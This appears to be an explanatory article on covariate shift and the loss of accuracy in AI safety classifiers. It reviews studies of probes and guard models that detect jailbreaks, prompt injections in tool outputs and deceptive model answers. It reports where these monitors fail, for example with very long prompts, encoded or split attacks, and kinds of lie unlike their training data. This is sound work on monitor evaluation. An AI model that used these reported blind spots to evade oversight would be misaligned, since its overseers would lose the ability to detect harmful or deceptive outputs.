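# Transfer of classifier accuracy under covariate shift between training and deployment

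## What does it mean for a classifier's accuracy to transfer under covariate shift?

A classifier sorts inputs into classes, and its accuracy is the share of inputs it sorts correctly. Developers measure accuracy on examples they have gathered and labelled, then run the classifier on different inputs, such as those from other users, longer documents or a later year. Covariate shift is a change in the inputs that leaves the rule linking each input to its correct label unchanged. (Statisticians call input variables "covariates".) Accuracy transfers to the extent that the figure measured on the developers' examples still holds on the new inputs.

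This matters most where labels from the new setting arrive late or never, as is usually the case for safety classifiers. These classifiers label prompts, responses or a model's internal states as, for example, harmful or harmless, or deceptive or honest. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind built safety classifiers to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which closely resemble the ordinary prompts of people defending their own systems. Versions of these classifiers now run in Gemini, the company's language model. The paper highlights that such classifiers fail when the inputs in production differ from those in training.

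### Linear probes

The classifiers in that work are probes, meaning small models that read a language model's internal activations instead of its text. A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each of its layers it computes a long list of numbers for every token. That list is the activation vector, x. In the models that Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, examined, x has between 3,584 and 5,120 entries. A linear probe has one weight for each entry, collected in a vector w, plus a constant c, and it computes

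score(x) = w · x + c.

The system flags an input if its score exceeds a threshold τ. Training sets w and c, usually by logistic regression, so that harmful examples in the labelled data score high and harmless ones score low.

Probe designs differ in how they turn the activation vectors from many tokens into one score. Tsatsos averages the activations over a prompt's last eight tokens. The basic linear probe in Kramár and colleagues averages the scores over all tokens. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes probes that score a model's answer token by token as it streams out and smooth the scores with a running average. All of these probes need little extra compute because the language model has already computed the activations.

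A linear probe's score depends only on how far x lies along the direction w, so moving x any distance at right angles to w does not change the score.

### Risk, accuracy and AUROC

Write S for the source distribution, the population of labelled examples on which developers train and test the classifier, and T for the target distribution, the population it meets in deployment. Let D stand for either one. The risk of a classifier h on D is its expected loss there:

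R_D(h) = E_D[ℓ(h(x), y)],

where y is the correct label and the loss ℓ puts a number on how bad a given prediction is. With a loss of 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, the risk is the error rate, and accuracy is 1 − R_D(h). Training mostly uses smoother losses, such as the logistic or the squared loss, since the 0/1 loss gives an optimiser no slope to follow.

Some error is unavoidable. If careful raters split 90 to 10 over a certain kind of post, no classifier can match a randomly chosen rater on such posts more than 90% of the time. Excess risk excludes this unavoidable error by subtracting the lowest risk that any classifier could achieve on D from the classifier's risk on D. A classifier can therefore lose accuracy in a new domain with no rise in excess risk, because the new inputs are harder.

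Accuracy also overstates a classifier's performance when harmful inputs are rare. If one prompt in a hundred is harmful, a classifier that flags nothing is 99% accurate. So evaluators also report the true-positive rate (the share of harmful inputs flagged) and the false-positive rate (the share of harmless inputs flagged). The operating point is the pair of rates at the deployed threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful example scores above a random harmless one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect ranking.

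### Covariate, label and concept shift

The joint distribution of inputs and labels factors in two ways, p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) and p(x, y) = p(y) p(x|y). The standard kinds of shift differ in which factor moves. Covariate shift means that

p_S(x) ≠ p_T(x), while p_S(y|x) = p_T(y|x).

The term "covariate shift" goes back to Hidetoshi Shimodaira's 2000 paper, *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, which he wrote with sample surveys in mind. Kouw and Loog (2018) give an everyday example in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*. Someone stands on a city's main square and asks passers-by whether the city is overcrowded. People from the outskirts hardly appear in the sample, so the tally is wrong even though every answer is honest. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, define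 the same condition but call it "individual selection bias".

In content moderation, a change in input length can cause covariate shift. A request for working ransomware is as harmful on page forty of a pasted document as it is alone, so the correct label is the same. But the long document produces activations unlike any in a training set of short prompts, and Kramár and colleagues found that existing probe designs have difficulty with this shift.

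Label shift (Kouw and Loog call it prior shift) means that the mix of classes changes while each class looks the same as before: p(y) moves and p(x|y) stays. Suppose a spam campaign raises the share of scams on a messaging service from 1% to 20%, with no change in how scams or ordinary messages read. Take a message about a missed parcel, of a sort ten times as common among scams as among ordinary messages. Before the campaign such a message was a scam about 9% of the time. During it, the figure is 71%. So p(y|x) has changed, and this is not covariate shift. (The exception is when the text settles the label completely. Then there are no ambiguous messages whose odds could move, and a change in the mix of classes is a covariate shift too.)

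Concept shift is a change in p(y|x). In its pure form, the inputs stay the same but their labels change, which happens in moderation whenever someone rewrites the policy. *Case as Judge* (2026) introduces a dataset of 50,000 social-media posts in which a policy change alters the label of 10,000. A classifier that reproduced every old label perfectly would score 80% against the new labels for the same posts. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) describes this kind of change in a working moderation system, where experts relabel a fixed reference set under the new guidelines and the company maps which items moved from one label to another.

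A deployed classifier can apply the wrong rule and face new kinds of input at the same time. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, give these as the two common reasons why safety classifiers fail: the classifier applies the policy of its training data instead of the deployer's, and traffic drifts. The two problems need different data to fix. Under covariate shift, unlabelled inputs from T are already useful because p(y|x) is the same as in S. Under concept shift, adaptation is impossible without labelled examples from T, as Kouw and Loog point out.

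### What a held-out test set measures

The usual evaluation is to split the labelled data at random, train on one part and test on the other. This detects a classifier that has only memorised its training examples, but it doesn't measure accuracy under shift, because both parts come from S.

For a fixed classifier h and n independent test examples from S, Hoeffding's inequality puts the measured error within √(ln(2/δ) / 2n) of the true error on S, R_S(h), with probability at least 1 − δ. At 95% confidence, this margin is 1.4 percentage points with 10,000 examples and 0.14 with a million. Kouw and Loog stress that the inequality limits how far a sample average strays from its own expectation and does not bound the risk under any other distribution. More test data from S therefore gives a more precise estimate of source accuracy but does not reduce the uncertainty about target accuracy.

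Under covariate shift one can say exactly where the difference comes from. Let e(x) be the probability that h is wrong on input x. This depends only on h and on p(y|x), so it is the same function in both domains. R_S(h) is the average of e(x) over source inputs and R_T(h) is its average over target inputs, and only the weights differ. Imagine a moderation classifier that errs on 1% of plain posts and 20% of sarcastic ones. If sarcasm makes up 5% of S, the test reports an error of about 2%. On a forum where 40% of posts are sarcastic, the error is 8.6%. The classifier has not got worse at anything; it just meets its weak spot more often. (If the density ratio r(x), how much more likely each input is under T than under S, were known and finite, weighting the test examples by it would correct the estimate.)

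Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, show that an unweighted source test can be badly misleading. They fitted straight lines to a curved function, with 150 training inputs clustered around 1 and test inputs clustered around 2, and used cross-validation (repeated held-out testing within the training data) to choose a setting of the fitting method. Over 1,000 repetitions, the setting chosen by ordinary cross-validation gave a mean target error of 0.356, compared with 0.077 for cross-validation weighted by the density ratio and 0.069 for the best available setting. The function was the same in training and testing, so the extra error was due to covariate shift alone.

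In a weaker sense of transfer, models keep their ranking even when their accuracies change, and benchmarks do rather well by this standard. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that accuracies do not replicate from one dataset to another, even between similar ones, while model rankings do to a surprising degree. Researchers built a deliberately noisy image dataset to differ as much as possible from the standard one, ImageNet, retrained the key models of the ImageNet era on it, and got the same ranking. A stable ranking helps somebody choose between models, but somebody who has to know how many harmful prompts will get through needs the accuracy itself.

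### A classifier that reads the wrong feature

A small example, similar to one in Zhao (2026), *From Approximation to Emergence*, shows how far accuracy can fall. Each prompt has two features with values +1 or −1. Feature a records whether the content is harmful in substance. Feature b records the format, say +1 for the elaborate role-play framing typical of jailbreak collections (prompts that try to talk a model out of its safeguards) and −1 for plain text. The correct label y is +1 for "harmful". In both domains, y agrees with a 95% of the time, b gives no further information about y once a is known, and both values of a are equally common. Only the rate at which a and b agree changes, from 99% in S to 50% in T.

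| a | b | Share of S | Share of T | Chance that y = +1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +1 | +1 | 49.5% | 25% | 95% |
| +1 | −1 | 0.5% | 25% | 95% |
| −1 | +1 | 0.5% | 25% | 5% |
| −1 | −1 | 49.5% | 25% | 5% |

The last column is the same for both domains, so this is covariate shift in the strict sense.

A classifier that predicts y from a is right 95% of the time in S and in T. No classifier can do better in either. A classifier that predicts y from b is right in two cases: when b agrees with a and a agrees with y, or when both disagree. In S that gives

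0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.941,

and in T

0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.50.

The classifier that relies on format scores 94.1% on the source test but performs at chance in deployment. Its excess risk rises from 0.9 to 45 percentage points, and its AUROC falls from 0.941 to 0.5.

The source test can barely tell the two classifiers apart. On 1,000 test prompts, each measured accuracy has a margin of about 1.4 points either way, which is more than the gap of 0.9. Running both on the same prompts helps, since they differ only where a and b differ, but that is about ten prompts in the thousand. And a developer who has trained only the format reader has nothing to compare it with, and sees a respectable 94%. (The ranking, by the way, does transfer here: the content reader wins in both domains.)

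A linear probe on these features computes w_a·a + w_b·b. With positive weights and a threshold of zero, its classification follows the feature with the larger weight. Weights of 1 for a and 0.9 for b give the content reader, and the reverse gives the format reader. A small difference between two training runs can therefore determine whether accuracy in T is 95% or 50%. Training data from S favour a, but only through the rare prompts on which the features disagree. A training set of 200 prompts contains two such prompts on average, and 13% of the time it contains none. In that case, a and b are identical in the training data, and no training method can use the data to choose between them.

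Format is a shortcut here, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. Real benchmarks contain many shortcuts. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes on 18 datasets for detecting malicious prompts, of which six are wholly malicious and five wholly benign. Any feature that identifies one of these eleven datasets also identifies the label. A probe can therefore score very well on a test set from the same 18 sources by learning that "samples formatted like WildJailbreak are malicious" (WildJailbreak is one of the jailbreak datasets). *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes the general pattern, with cases from medical imaging to language processing. One training procedure can return many predictors that perform equally well on held-out data but may behave very differently once deployed.

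Whether the 94.1% accuracy on S was informative about T depended on which inputs S covers and the directions in which it varies. Prompts whose content and format disagree make up 1% of S and half of T, so the source test included very few of them. Overlap conditions, which limit how large r(x) can get, are one way to rule out such a gap in coverage. When a is plotted against b, nearly all of S lies at the two ends of one diagonal, where the features rise and fall together. S scarcely varies across that diagonal, but only variation in that direction shows which feature should have the larger weight. T varies equally in both directions, and the covariance ratio κ measures this mismatch between S and T.

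These are nearly the same with two features and four kinds of prompt, but they can differ with several thousand activations. If the correct rule is linear, a probe can correctly classify inputs that were not in S, provided S varied enough in the directions that lead to them.

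## How much accuracy do safety classifiers lose on data from a new source?

Measured losses range from about one percentage point to nearly all of a classifier's ability to catch attacks. The measured loss depends on what changed in the data, on the classifier's design and, heavily, on which metric the researchers report.

### Holding out one dataset at a time

Fomin measured how much accuracy probes lose on data from a new source, using a collection of 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. A probe can score well on this collection just by recognising the datasets' formatting. The prompts include direct harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in an email, a document or a tool's output for the model to read. The main probe is a logistic regression on one activation vector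 per prompt, taken at the end of the user's message from the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta.

Ordinary cross-validation splits the pooled prompts at random, so every dataset appears in both training and testing. Leave-one-dataset-out testing trains on all the datasets but one, tests on the missing one, and repeats this for each dataset. Fomin merged two of the 18 datasets because they share a system prompt, which left 17 rounds. Ordinary cross-validation gave an AUROC of 0.996, and leave-one-dataset-out testing gave 0.912. This means the share of malicious–harmless pairs that the probe ranks in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

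The same comparison on three other models gave drops of 8.0 points for Gemma-3-27B, 15.4 for Qwen-3.5-4B and 16.5 for Qwen-3.5-2B. All four models scored at least 0.996 in cross-validation, so those scores did not indicate that two of the models would lose about twice as much as the other two.

Individual datasets vary more. Six of them come with an official test split, so Fomin could compare accuracy on a dataset when the probe had trained on it and when it had not. On one, called safeguard, accuracy fell from 97.9% to 96.7%. On another, jayavibhav, it fell from 94.5% to 69.1%. On Enron, a corpus of ordinary business emails, it fell from 99.2% to 82.6%, so a probe that had never seen these emails flagged about one in six as malicious. (The two accuracies for a dataset come from different samples of it, so small differences mean little.)

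The type of attack does not reliably predict which datasets a probe will do poorly on. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, yet the Llama probe caught 91% of AdvBench and 43% of HarmBench when each was left out of training. For InjecAgent, a set of injections hidden in tool outputs, the Llama probe caught 98.9% and the Qwen-3.5-2B probe caught none.

Holding out one dataset at a time can still overestimate accuracy on a new source, because the held-out dataset often resembles some of those left in training. When Fomin instead withheld whole categories of prompt, so that AdvBench and HarmBench were both missing from training, average accuracy on the two fell from 71.1% to 44.6%.

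### Shortcuts, and attempts to remove them

To see what such probes rely on, Fomin trained others on features from a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that rewrites an activation vector as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, each of which ideally stands for one concept. A linear classifier gives feature j a coefficient w_j. Retraining without dataset i gives a new coefficient, w_j^(−i), and the feature's retention is the worst ratio over all the datasets:

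r_j = min_i w_j^(−i) / w_j.

If the retention r_j is close to 1, the feature keeps its weight whichever dataset is left out. If it is close to 0, the weight depended on one particular dataset, and a negative value means that the weight changed sign. Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut when its retention is below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest coefficients, 14 are shortcuts on Llama (28%) and 22 on Gemma (44%). On Llama, lowering the cut-off to 0.3 reduces the share to 14%, and raising it to 0.7 increases the share to 56%.

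Eight of Llama's 14 shortcuts hardly separate malicious from harmless prompts and mostly indicate a prompt's source. The other six are harder to spot because they fire much more often on malicious prompts than on harmless ones, so they look like real signs of an attack. One of these six keeps only 3% of its weight when the jayavibhav dataset is left out.

These features contain information about a prompt's source that a probe can use. A classifier that Fomin trained to identify the source dataset from them was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. This makes shortcuts a plausible cause of the lost accuracy, but the evidence for this is weak. Deleting all 14 shortcut features changed the average AUROC on the mixed datasets from 0.867 to 0.866, because other features made up for them. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts explain the drop.

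Fomin also tried seven standard remedies. Three reweighted the training examples to keep large datasets or common attack categories from dominating, and one balanced the two classes. Another, domain-adversarial training, penalises the network for features that let a second classifier identify which dataset an example came from. The best of the seven, deleting the shortcut features on Gemma, gained 0.7 points.

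Fomin also tried finding the 16 directions in activation space that best identify the dataset and removing them before training the probe. Performance on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 points overall, while removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. The effect varied widely between datasets, with a gain of 21.4 points on a set of email injections and a loss of 34.4 on InjecAgent. Some of the directions that identify a prompt's origin seem to also help identify whether it is malicious, in which case no projection can cleanly remove one kind of information and keep the other. The search over settings was not exhaustive, particularly for adversarial training, so a better-tuned version might still help.

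### Much longer prompts

Fomin's datasets differ in many ways at once. Kramár and colleagues isolated one change, prompt length, when detecting cyberattack requests to Gemini. They trained probes on short prompts and short conversations, then tested them on long prompts made mostly of code from public repositories. In the harmful prompts, the request comes before, after or among the code. The harmless long prompts average more than 900,000 tokens.

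The basic linear probe, which averages its score over all tokens, missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of long ones. A 200-token request makes up only 0.02% of a 900,000-token prompt, so even a very high score on those tokens barely changes the average. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, did little better, missing 10.0% of short attacks and 87.9% of long ones. Both probes raised false alarms on at most 0.5% of long harmless prompts, so a developer who tracked only false alarms would not have noticed the missed attacks.

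The attention probe is capable of the task. When the team trained the same design on long prompts as well, it missed only 1.3% of the long attacks, but training cost 22 times as much. Their cheaper solution was to change how the probe combines its token scores. It takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest window. This probe, trained on short prompts alone, missed 8.6% of short attacks and 3.0% of long ones, with false alarms on 1.2% of long harmless prompts. (It probably did not find long attacks easier as such, since the two test sets contain different requests.)

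Taking the maximum token score can cause false positives on long prompts, because a longer prompt has more harmless tokens that could score high. One variant that relied on the highest-scoring single tokens caught every long attack but flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts.

The problem can affect language models as well as probes. When the team asked language models to judge the prompts directly, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the smallest they tried, missed 11.4% of short attacks and 55.4% of long ones. The larger Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.6% of short attacks and 6.1% of long ones.

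### Shorter texts and other languages

A 2026 competition produced a shift in the opposite direction. PAN, a series of public contests in text analysis, included a task on the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026) describes a task in which entrants receive a user's query, the reasoning and the final answer, and must decide whether the reasoning is safe. The queries include openly harmful requests, disguised ones, and harmless questions that contain alarming words.

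*Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026) reports one entrant's attempts. The training examples were all in one language and averaged 40 to 56 reasoning steps, while the test examples came in more than 15 languages and averaged five steps. Condrey scored the systems by macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that should have been flagged) and recall (the share of items that should have been flagged that were). With equally common classes, flipping a coin scores about 0.5.

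XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual text model that Condrey fine-tuned for the task, scored 0.834 in validation and 0.448 on the test. A logistic regression on word frequencies fell from 0.793 to 0.500, and two simpler methods also fell. Condrey writes that the best model in validation scored lowest on the test, but in the paper's own figures the two simpler methods scored lower, at 0.362 and 0.350. The four methods ranked in roughly the same order in validation and on the test.

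What worked better was to train nothing on the task's data. Condrey asked a language model whether the query was harmful, searched the reasoning for refusals with patterns in 22 languages, and called an example unsafe if the query was harmful and no refusal turned up. That scored 0.64, and a more elaborate version reached 0.66 and third place out of seven teams. The winning team scored 0.75. So the test was hard for everybody, but it was not so hard that 0.448 was the best one could do. (These are one entrant's classifiers, and other teams' trained models may have fallen less.)

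### Different kinds of deception

For probes that detect deception, the new source is usually a new kind of lie. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied a probe trained on pairs of prompts. One prompt tells the language model, Gemma 2 9B, to pretend to be honest and the other tells it to pretend to be deceptive, but both continue with the same factual statement. The probe learns to tell from the model's activations which instruction the prompt contained. The team then tested it on ten datasets where the model gives its own answers in more realistic situations, such as hiding insider trading or protecting an employer's reputation.

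The standard version of this probe averaged an AUROC of 0.689 over the ten datasets, ranging from 0.374 to 0.984. The team also trained a separate probe on part of each dataset and tested it on the rest, and these probes scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. So for almost every kind of deception in the study, some linear rule on the same model's activations separates honest from deceptive answers nearly perfectly, but training on the standard data produces a different rule.

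The score of 0.374 is worse than guessing, because the probe more often than not rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies. The score comes from a dataset in which the model is under pressure to say something false. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson whose instructions allow downplaying awkward facts. It answers a question about the 737 MAX truthfully, but the standard probe flags the answer. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the probe treats the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

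To test whether better instructions could fix this, the team wrote dozens of alternative pairs, many aimed at a particular kind of deception such as concealment or bluffing. The best single probe, chosen on a small validation sample, averaged 0.721. Choosing the best targeted probe for each dataset separately gave 0.797, but that figure is inflated because the probes were chosen after seeing the results. For a fairer check, the team chose a probe on half of a dataset and ranked all of the probes on the other half. The chosen probe came first 45% of the time, against about 6% by chance, so the benefit of matching probes to datasets is partly real. The targeted probes still scored about 20 points below probes trained on the target data.

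Across 2,000 probes, the wording of the instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of factual statements for 2.5%. Collecting facts about more subjects would not have improved the probe much, even though it would have made the training set more varied.

### Guard models that read text

Many deployed safety classifiers are guard models, which are language models that read the text itself. They also lose accuracy on data that differs from their training data. Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, fine-tuned a small text model to detect prompt injections, and it scored 100% on a random split. When training excluded three types of attack (encoded text, instructions split into pieces, and other languages), accuracy was 75.5% on a test set in which those types made up 60% of the attacks. The random split was especially easy because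 70% of its test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt.

The loss was also easy to repair. Adding 24 examples of the encoded and split attacks to the training data raised accuracy from 66.7% to 96.5% on the subset that Akhi used to study coverage. Using a larger training set or a larger model without such examples made no comparable difference. This repair is possible only if someone already knows which attacks are missing from the training data.

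Published guard models can do well on one kind of prompt and poorly on another. A detector from the company ProtectAI caught all 300 of Akhi's encoded attacks but missed about a fifth of the ordinary injections. Akhi's own classifier caught all the ordinary injections but 18% of the encoded attacks. A detector from another company, deepset, caught every attack but also wrongly flagged 332 of 418 harmless prompts (79%). On Fomin's datasets, a deepset detector flagged 82% of harmless prompts.

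Specialist vocabulary can also reduce accuracy. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,275 expert-labeled examples from finance, medicine and law. One prompt asks how to obscure high "haircuts" in asset valuations, which only a reader who knows the term would recognize as a request to hide risk. WildGuard, a general-purpose guard model, trailed a model trained for these fields by up to 8.9% on prompts and 15.3% on responses. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) reports the largest drop in this group. The best of its ten guard models fell from 91.0% accuracy on public prompts to 33.8% on 145 new ones, though nearly all the new prompts were harmful, while the public set included both harmful and harmless prompts.

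### Why the losses are hard to compare

| Study | Classifier | What is new | Metric | Familiar data | New data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fomin | Linear probe, Llama-3.1-8B | A whole dataset | Pooled AUROC | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Fomin | Linear probe, Qwen-3.5-2B | A whole dataset | Pooled AUROC | 0.998 | 0.829 |
| Fomin | Linear probe, Llama-3.1-8B | The jayavibhav dataset | Accuracy | 94.5% | 69.1% |
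| Kramár and colleagues | Linear probe, average over tokens | Very long prompts | Attacks caught | 86.3% | 0.9% |
| Kramár and colleagues | Probe using the highest ten-token window | Very long prompts | Attacks caught | 91.4% | 97.0% |
| Condrey | XLM-RoBERTa | Shorter texts, more languages | Macro F1 | 0.834 | 0.448 |
| Natarajan and colleagues | Standard deception probe | Realistic deception | Mean AUROC | At least 0.993 on nine of ten datasets | 0.689 |
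| Akhi | Fine-tuned text model | Three types of attack | Accuracy | 100% | 75.5% |

The last two columns mean different things in different rows. In the rows from Fomin and from Natarajan and colleagues, both columns use the same kind of test data, but only one uses a classifier trained on such data. The gap between them is the loss from having no training data from the target, which is close to a difference in excess risk. In the rows from Kramár and colleagues and from Condrey, the classifier stays fixed and the test data change, so part of the gap may exist because the new examples are harder, or easier, for any classifier.

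AUROC is undefined for the 11 single-class datasets in Fomin's collection because it requires examples of both classes. Accuracy can still be computed, but on a wholly malicious dataset it measures only the share of attacks caught, so a probe that flags everything scores 100%.

Fomin pools the predictions for all the held-out datasets, which come from 17 separately trained probes, and computes one AUROC. If one probe gives generally higher scores than the others, the pooled AUROC can fall even though each probe ranks its own dataset perfectly. Pooling also gives a lot of weight to easy harmless datasets, where performance barely drops. On the five datasets with a reasonable mix of classes, the weighted gap was 12.5 points, compared with 8.4 for the pooled AUROC. AUROCs on individual mixed datasets ranged from 0.655 to 0.994, while the pooled figure was 0.912. The 0.689 for deception probes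 is a plain average of ten separate AUROCs, so the difference between it and 0.912 does not show that deception is 22 points harder.

Unlike AUROC, accuracy depends on the choice of threshold. On the same held-out predictions, Fomin's Llama probe has an AUROC of 0.912 and an accuracy of 81.8% at the default threshold. A probe can rank new inputs well even if its threshold is wrong for them. Accuracy and F1 also depend on how common each class is. Two thirds of Akhi's test prompts are malicious, so a rule that flags every prompt gets 66.0% accuracy, not far below the trained classifier's 75.5%. The rule's F1 is higher than the classifier's, at 79.5% compared with 77.9%.

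Composite scores can hide a failure. Kramár and colleagues rank their classifiers by a weighted error that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, which makes sense for a product with very few attackers among its users. The averaging linear probe has an error of 6.2% by that measure, although it misses nearly every long attack.

Finally, a classifier can lose points on a new benchmark because the benchmark's labels follow a different policy. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) used two language models to compare the labels in several public safety benchmarks with their own company's policy. Both models found that the label conflicted with the policy for 16% of the requests. After the team removed those items, the F1 of one guard model, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, rose from 0.712 to 0.845 on one benchmark and from 0.698 to 0.955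 on another. The two judges were also among the models in the comparison, which may have biased the choice of items to remove. The team also tested Qwen3Guard, a guard model that sorts requests into safe, controversial and unsafe, on their own benchmark. Its F1 was 0.784 when they counted "controversial" as harmful and 0.640 when they did not.

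## Is the change really covariate shift, with the correct labels unchanged?

Bounds on accuracy under covariate shift assume that p(y|x) is the same in S and T. If it isn't, the bounds can fail without warning. For example, the policy change in *Case as Judge* changed the labels but not the posts. The density ratio r(x) is therefore 1 everywhere, so a bound based on r(x) predicts no loss of accuracy, however many labels changed.

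An extra term can account for the change in labels. Suppose each input has a single correct label, y_S(x) under the source's rule and y_T(x) under the target's. If a classifier h is wrong about x under the target's rule, then either it is also wrong under the source's rule or the two rules disagree about x. So

P_T(h(x) ≠ y_T(x)) ≤ P_T(h(x) ≠ y_S(x)) + P_T(y_S(x) ≠ y_T(x)).

Covariate-shift bounds limit only the first term on the right. The second term is the share of deployment inputs whose label differs between the two rules, and it can be anything from 0 to 1.

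### The deployer has a different policy

A joke about drugs may be fine on a comedy forum but not in a homework app for children. *FlexGuard* (2026) defines the correct label as depending on both the input and how strictly the deployment enforces its rules. Its benchmark scores classifiers under strict, moderate and loose enforcement.

A mismatch between two policies is mildest when one is only stricter or looser than the other. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) describes a condition called covariate shift with posterior drift, in which p_T(y = +1 | x) is an increasing function of p_S(y = +1 | x). Inputs then keep the same order from least to most likely to be harmful, even if the cut-off moves. Two policies that forbid different kinds of content will usually break this condition.

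Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, tested classifiers on datasets with different labeling rules. They trained the classifiers on WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset with 86,800 training examples, many of them adversarial. Their linear probe, which averages the activations of Google's Gemma-3-27B over a prompt's tokens, scored an F1 of 86.9% on the WildGuardMix test set. On ToxicChat, a set of prompts from real chatbot users, it caught 78.7% of the toxic prompts, but only 32.8% of the prompts it flagged were toxic. On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, the figures were 85.4% and 54.1%.

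The team attributes the low precision mainly to different rules about what counts as harmful. ToxicChat labels as harmless both "Show me some bikini wallpapers" and a request for a love story in which the girl dies. Nonlinear classifiers trained on WildGuardMix flagged both requests, and the team considers flagging them reasonable.

Much of the low precision on ToxicChat has a simpler cause, though. Only about 7% of its prompts are toxic. If π is the share of harmful prompts, t the true-positive rate and f the false-positive rate, then

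precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

With π = 0.07, t = 0.787 and f = 0.125, this gives a precision of 32%. With the same t and f but equally common classes, it would be 86%. On the OpenAI dataset, where 31% of the texts are harmful, equal classes would raise precision only from 54% to 72%, because the probe flags a third of the harmless texts. A difference in policy is a more plausible explanation there, but we can't tell from a few hand-picked examples how many of the false alarms it accounts for. On ToxicChat, a difference in policy can't account for all the false alarms, because a more flexible classifier trained on the same labels flagged 8.0% of the harmless prompts instead of 12.5% and caught more of the toxic ones.

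Relabelling the data is a better test. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) relabelled 32,460 examples from nine safety datasets, including the three above, using a single list of 15 kinds of harm. They fine-tuned guard models on seven of the datasets and held out ToxicChat and the OpenAI set. The accuracy of one model, Qwen3Guard-8B, fell from 89.0% on familiar datasets to 81.5% on the held-out ones, and its F1 fell from 91.3% to 36.9%.

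Unsafe examples are rarer in the held-out datasets, which lowers F1, but Qwen3Guard-8B also misses a much larger share of them. Its accuracy and F1 together imply that it correctly flagged 5.4% of all examples. Another model in the comparison correctly flagged 15.4%, so at least 15.4% of the examples are unsafe. Qwen3Guard-8B therefore caught at most about 35% of the unsafe examples, compared with at least 83% on familiar datasets, even though one policy was used throughout.

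### The labels come from different annotators

Annotators make mistakes and read borderline cases differently even when they follow the same written policy. Both can change a classifier's measured accuracy even when its true accuracy stays the same. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 5% of inputs and 10% of the target labels are wrong at random. Its measured error is then 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 14%.

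Mo and colleagues used three language models as their first annotators, and all three agreed on 20,133 examples, or 62%. Human annotators decided the rest. (The models had to agree on the kind of harm as well as on whether there was any, so they probably agreed more often about safety alone.)

Datasets also differ in what the annotators label. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes an audit of several benchmarks in which some labels apply to a prompt alone and others to a prompt with its response. Oldfield and colleagues encountered this with BeaverTails, where each label applies to a question together with its answer. A dangerous question followed by a refusal can be labeled safe, so the label is only a rough guide to whether the question was harmful.

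### The classifier's features leave something out

Covariate shift can hold for the full text of a prompt but not for the features that a classifier reads. Take the earlier example with two features, content a and format b, which agree 99% of the time in S and 50% in T. Given both features, the probability of harm is the same in S and T. Now hide a. In either domain D,

p_D(y = +1 | b) = Σ_a p(y = +1 | a, b) · p_D(a | b).

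The first factor in the sum is the same in S and T, but the second differs. For a prompt in the role-play format (b = +1), the probability of harm is 94.1% in S and 50% in T, which matches the accuracy of the classifier that relied on format. Half of the prompts have b = +1 in both domains, so the distribution of b does not change. So the change is a pure covariate shift when the input is (a, b) but a pure concept shift when the input is b alone.

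Hiding b instead does no damage, because b adds nothing about the label once a is known. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* relates this to statistical sufficiency, meaning that the remaining features keep everything the input reveals about the label. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) similarly argues that covariate shift in x need not carry over to learned features φ(x), and that only an invertible φ preserves it for arbitrary distributions. Feature designers therefore face a trade-off, because discarding details that distinguish S from T makes the two overlap more but may remove what kept the labelling rule stable.

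Prompt injection is a practical case. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, study agents, which are language models that act through tools such as email. They define an injection as text in a tool's output that asks the agent to do something other than what its user requested. An instruction to pay a certain account may therefore be an injection in one conversation and part of the task in another. A filter that reads only the tool's output can't tell which, so its p(y|x) depends on what users in that domain usually ask for. A probe on the agent's activations can in principle do better because the agent has read the whole conversation. (Even if the rule is stable given the activations, it may not be linear in them, which is a separate problem.)

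### Probes that respond to phrasing

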